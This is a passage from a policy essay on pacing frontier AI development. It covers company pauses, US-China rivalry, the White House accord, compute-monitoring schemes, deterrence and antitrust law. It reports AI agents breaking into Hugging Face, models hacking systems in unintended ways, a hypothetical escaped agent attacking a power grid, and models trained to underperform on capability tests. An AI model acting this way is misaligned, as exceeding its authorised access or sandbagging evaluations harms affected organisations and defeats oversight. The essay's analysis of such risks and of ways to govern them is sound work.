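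Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile account. Epoch's median leader stayed in front for seven weeks, only one week longer than that delay. Anthropic may have lost more of its lead by holding back Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

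Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, after deciding to postpone pretraining. A delay at the start of training affects products only months later, so it is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose its position because of this one.

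The stock market reaction is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out, but index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion on the first day, but its value had since fallen to around $1.3 trillion. AI shares in general had also been falling.

Tech Trenches's more basic complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The blog also points out that Anthropic itself decides which research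 counts as safety work under the 14-day rule.

The same prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But part of the delay probably serves Anthropic's competitive interests, because anyone who stole the weights of its next model would get the benefit of the training without paying for it. Time spent preventing that theft could preserve a lead, so the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic will slow down when safety and competition conflict.

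OpenAI has made a more visible sacrifice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the company put off listing its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A private company does not have to explain a delayed product to public shareholders every quarter, though it still needs investors' money.

### Whether one company could stop by itself

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter said that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents this as a prisoner's dilemma. The pauses show that the letter's claim is too strong, because companies can slow down alone for weeks, and sometimes months. The dispute is about whether one can stop alone for long enough to make a difference.

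Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, thinks companies use coordination as an excuse. He told Reed in an August 2026 interview that none of the companies' chief executives wanted to hear the argument for stopping: "They only want to do the non-unilateral things." People with very different politics have said much the same. Vice President JD Vance advised, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suspects that companies asking for government intervention want protection from competitors. Amodei says companies need an exemption from competition law before they can agree to slow down together. That may be true, but a company can stop its own training without making an agreement with anyone.

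The usual reply to calls for one developer to stop is that a less careful rival would take the lead. The writer Scott Alexander made this argument most fully in an essay against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that without one, the outcome will depend partly on whether the leading companies take alignment seriously. If the most worried companies stopped and the most worried employees resigned, people who worry less would do the work. Alexander therefore wants to campaign for a global pause while also preparing for a world without one.

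Irving replies that this attacks a weak version of the proposal. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a company that stops frontier training, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research, and moves the staff involved to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its rivals do not follow, it resumes. The company can define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that several companies and countries accept.

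An example with invented numbers shows why a limited pause might be worth trying. Suppose a race lasts two years, and a developer gets 2 points for each month in which everyone hurries, 4 if everyone is careful, and 1 if it alone is careful. A developer that pauses alone for two months loses 2 points, but it gains 44 if its rivals then join for the remaining 22 months. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of their joining is more than about 5%. The calculation would change completely if a two-month lead were enough to win the race, or if rivals saw the pause as an opportunity.

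Deciding when to resume would be difficult. Rivals might announce a pause and keep training in secret, or slow down a little and claim to have followed. Irving points out that companies do not usually act on such ambiguous evidence. He uses this to argue against Alexander that promising to pause if others do is not necessarily easier than simply pausing, but the same problem applies to the decision to resume in his own plan. A company under pressure from investors might resume at the first ambiguous sign that rivals had not paused.

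Mowshowitz thinks people who may be helping to build something that kills everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that the existence of rivals isn't automatically good enough. He also considers it obvious that people who resign and raise the alarm have an effect. Coxon's resignation supports this view, since it came before several rival chief executives first called publicly for a slowdown, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic's whole safety team had left with him.

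Irving is more convincing on short, conditional pauses. The companies have already shown that they can survive them, and even a failed attempt would reveal something about their rivals. Alexander's worry applies more strongly to a permanent withdrawal by the most careful developer, provided it really is more careful and uses its position to make AI safer. Anthropic's November delay is the closest example so far of Irving's proposal, but the company did not stop capability research or make resuming depend on what its rivals did.

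### The United States and China

American politicians often give competition with China as the reason not to slow down. President Trump said that any slowdown would benefit only China, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that rushing to regulate would mean losing "the race to China". A government could resolve the rivalry between companies by making them all slow down together, but it has a reason not to if it believes it is in a race with another country.

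Budgets also reflect priorities. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American counterpart to Britain's AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, although most leading developers are American.

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to the Korea Times. Its lead in models is smaller, and Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had such a lead and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay would shorten it by between an eighth and a quarter. A series of such delays might put China in front, though one would not.

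The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. In the United States, superintelligence or something like it has been an explicit goal for some time. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission on relations with China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China has yet committed to a comparable race. A country can compete hard in AI without joining such a race, for example by trying to put good models into its factories and armed forces sooner than its rivals.

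China's government may not particularly want superintelligence, or it may want it but lack the computing power to try to build it. The American lead in computing capacity is consistent with both possibilities. If the United States slowed down out of caution, China would have little reason to overtake it if it did not want superintelligence, but might take the chance if only a shortage of chips had been holding it back. If Chinese developers gained more computing power, whether they used it for much larger training runs or to supply existing models to more users would help show which possibility is right.

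Chinese state media responded to Amodei's call for restraint by accusing him of using Cold War tactics to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Cyprus Mail. This is propaganda, but the suspicion behind it has some basis, since a freeze at present levels would leave American companies ahead. The accusation does not prove that China is racing for superintelligence, because a country that only wanted to avoid depending on American technology would also object.

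American officials could start a needless race if they wrongly think China is racing, but they might slow down and let China catch up if they wrongly think it is not. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Each government could therefore overestimate the other's progress and hurry to match advances the other has not made.

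## Whether rivals can slow down together

If rivals race only because each misjudges the other, better information might be enough to stop them. Most joint slowdowns would need more than that:

1. The rivals agree enough about the risk that each prefers slowing down together to racing.
2. They accept a limit that somebody can measure.
3. Each can check that the others are keeping to it.
4. A rival that breaks it loses more than it gains.

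The fourth condition matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by hurrying no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, the first three may be enough, because nobody wants to hurry while the others are careful.

People in AI now call a deliberate slowdown "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a country or worldwide build AI systems above a specified capability level. A developer can therefore pace its work without stopping it.

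### The employees' letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories want the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

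The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't say when anyone should use it. This probably helped them get so many signatures, and it made the letter easy for their employers to endorse, since a company gives up very little by supporting work on tools for slowing down. The letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about the speed of automated research, but it proposes no limit and no penalty.

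The AI Futures Project thinks governments don't need to wait for better tools. It says the United States could require its companies to pace frontier development today with "essentially no further preparation". It also suggests that domestic rules might come before an international agreement, although its own scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts the agreement first. Starting at home is simpler because the government already has authority over most of the leading developers, but domestic rules alone can't slow down developers in other countries.

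### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. With today's models, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

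1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

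A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to do so. The second and third steps would provide the limit, but in September Amodei did not say what that limit should be.

Amodei would like to gain a year or two, but he says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. American companies could not slow down for a year or two and stay ahead unless China slowed down too or the lead grew. This helps explain why he wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

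Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not back any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

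Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Of these five leaders, only Amodei and Altman committed their companies to anything new.

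### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers would also have to reach set safety thresholds before advancing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

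Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would keep its best model out of this research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so 75% of the time. The effect would be modest because research would continue with the previous model. But if AI sped up research until a new model arrived every 30 days, a 90-day wait would keep the research about three models behind. The rule would therefore restrict developers most when self-improvement was fastest, which is when people would most need the time.

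It is easy to check whether 90 days have passed, but harder to say which work counts as developing a successor. An engineer who uses a model to fix a training program may be helping both safety and capabilities. Anthropic's own rule has the same problem, because it exempts safety research. A company could also release many small updates and claim that none was a new frontier model.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a more flexible speed limit. Each developer would work out how fast it could safely advance with its present procedures and promise not to go faster. It could break the promise if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A voluntary promise probably needs such an exception, but a developer that trusts only itself will find the exception easy to use. A law that applied to every American developer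 would remove much of the excuse for going faster.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would have enough force. An unwilling company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to pausing without China, and that Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

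### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor would check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports.

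The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Models from two of the signatories had done so over the summer. The accord could improve control within a company, since a board committee that heard from an outside auditor might have asked why OpenAI staff kept resuming tests after alerts.

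The accord would do much less to slow a race, because it sets no limit on the pace of development and no penalty for breaking a promise. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also has no common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit might be far easier to pass than another's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a joint slowdown, called the accord a significant positive step.

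The accord may lead to stricter rules, since its text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, will deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

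### Laws that already bind developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among these risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the market.

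American states including California, Illinois and New York have acted in the absence of a federal law. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. These developers must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which matters because the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value in late November. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

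None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance, but they make a slowdown easier to arrange because they define which developers are covered and give officials regular information about them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. In August, the newsletter *AI Tech Brief* reported that many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress to propose a law on frontier AI.

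### The dialogue between the United States and China

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the U.S. statement uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". In both, the stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

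The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". If Bessent's account is right, the agreement goes further than the one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden said people should control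 decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI and would not slow down anyone training it.

At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Each position suits the country that holds it, because a common limit would favor the country that is behind over the one in front. That is a reason for caution about Xi's call, though he may be sincere.

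Three days before the summit, the United States announced new restrictions on exports of AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports warm words and a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. The incident channel could still be valuable. If an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power company from an American data centre, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

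| Text | Limit on pace | Way to check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | Asks for tools to be built | None |
| Amodei, September | Left for later agreement | Embedded evaluators | None specified |
| Amodei, November | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and safety thresholds | Audits and embedded evaluators | The government could block a model |
| White House accord | None | Outside auditors, with no common method | None |
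| US-China dialogue | None | None | None |
| EU law | None | Risk assessments and incident reports | Large fines or withdrawal of the model |
| California law | None | Published frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |

Amodei's November proposal is the only one with an entry in every column of the table, and no legislature has passed it. It also contains little about China, whose developers would have to accept a similar limit for a slowdown to last.

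### How rivals could check on each other

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that hold them need so much electricity and cooling that satellites can often find them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could use this. Chips would occasionally record a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which permitted training run had produced each fingerprint. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

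Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small sample of chips. If a developer used 5% of its declared chips for the run, inspectors who checked 60 declared chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But checking declared chips would never reveal a run on undeclared ones, so tracking chips is as important as inspecting them.

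The American chip restrictions of November 2026 show how hard it can be to count the chips a country is using. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that they were meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would have missed the ones Chinese companies were renting elsewhere.

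Developers could also get around a limit on computing power by using better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit within the limit in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or test models' capabilities directly. Developers could undermine those tests by training a model to do badly on them.

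Reinforcement learning also makes monitoring harder, because a model's many practice attempts look much like customer use from outside the data centre. Electricity use would show that the chips were busy but not what they were doing.

Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap by reading training plans, talking to engineers and checking in detail whether a company does what it claims. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Mowshowitz reports that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and sharing everything is expensive and inconvenient. Evaluators could also miss a project that nobody told them about, so protecting employees who report violations would help.

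Evaluators and chip inspections work well together because evaluators can see what a developer is doing, and inspections can show whether it is doing more somewhere else. Both seem feasible between American companies. Evaluators are much less likely between the United States and China, because each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying. The Soviet Union and the United States relied mainly on satellites to monitor their early arms agreements. They didn't accept extensive inspections on the ground until 1987, and governments may not have that long to agree on inspections for AI.

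### Deterrence instead of agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if a state tried to build an AI system that could dominate a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

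A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Knowing this, neither side would try to gain dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

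Deterrence can work even if the two states disagree about loss of control, because each only needs to fear the other's success. Instead of relying on inspections, each state spies on the other and sabotages projects that threaten it. But deterrence lacks a clear limit here, because a bid for superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, may look like ordinary product development until it is nearly finished.

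Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state might miss an algorithmic breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have also criticised the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but this strategy depends on striking first. It is closer to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor than to the Cold War standoff.

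Sabotage may also achieve too little. A country that loses a data centre still has its researchers, its algorithms and probably copies of its models elsewhere, so it might resume within months and hide the work better. Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states would consider sabotage if they felt threatened enough, which is a good reason for governments to set up ways of reassuring each other instead of relying on threats alone.

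### When slowing down together is illegal

American developers that agreed to slow down might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look very similar to such an agreement, since customers would wait longer for better products.

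Good intentions are not much of a defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

Agreements about the pace of technology have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the US government accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. AI developers would be agreeing to hold back a danger rather than a safety improvement, but a judge might find that difference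 less clear than the developers do.

Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, after an executive suggested on a call with investors that the company would stop a price war if its only rival did the same. A chief executive who says "we will pause if our competitors do" is making a similar offer, although about safety instead of prices. Anthropic would take less legal risk by announcing its own delay with no conditions, as it did in November.

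Developers can legally join in asking Congress for a law, and they can usually share information about security threats and develop common tests. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, but a president's signature on it does not exempt them from the Sherman Act, and states or private companies could sue even if the federal government did not. A law that held every developer to the same pace would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not need to agree with each other. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements, with government supervision to make it harder for companies to use safety as a cover for fixing prices.

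### The case against slowing

The most serious drawback of slowing down is that people would wait longer for whatever good AI can do. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion).

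This makes a slowdown look easy to justify, but only if the extra year makes AI safer. Developers might spend the year on products, or end it understanding alignment no better than before. Amodei answers that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which is plausible for the kinds of failure those models already show but less certain for a system capable enough to hide its failures.

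A slowdown also helps whoever stays out of it, whether that is a reckless developer or a government that would use AI to suppress its citizens. How serious this problem is depends on how long the slowdown lasts. The United States could probably slow down for a few months without losing its lead, but not for several years unless China joined or lacked the chips to catch up. Relying on export controls to limit China's chips gives its government less reason to agree to a joint limit if it sees cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies against autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises Amodei for treating cooperation that way in an essay he wrote in June.

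Safety rules could also protect the leading companies from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs cannot enter the market. It objects especially to letting the government block models, which it predicts would restrict open models that anyone can download and modify.

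Safety rules can favor large companies, which can pay for audits that small ones cannot. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by applying the rules only to developers above a certain size, as California does. Slowing the most advanced developers could even help smaller companies by giving them time to catch up, but a permanent freeze on all developers would keep the smaller ones behind. Open models are a harder case because their developers cannot recall them, and exempting them would leave the largest gap in any slowdown.

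Some critics doubt that the danger is near enough to justify slowing down. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that a capable AI system would have reason to avoid building a more capable successor, because it might not share the system's goals. He warns that policies aimed at an unlikely danger could slow innovation, delay discoveries that would make AI safer and distract people from more likely dangers. His argument is a good reply to scenarios in which a system decides to improve itself in secret, but it matters less when a company instructs its AI systems to work on their successors, as frontier developers now do.

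*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post by technologik, argues much as Narayanan and Kapoor do that the economy will adopt AI slowly even if models improve quickly, which would give society more time to adapt. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on their developer's own computers, so slow adoption would not have delayed the attack.

These objections are much stronger against slowing down now than against preparing for a slowdown. Governments may need years to track chips, train inspectors and write a workable exemption from antitrust law, and could not do it all in the weeks after an alarming discovery. Preparation is also dangerous, because a government that could monitor every large data centre would find it easier to take control of AI. Independent inspectors, and courts that can overrule the government, would reduce that danger.
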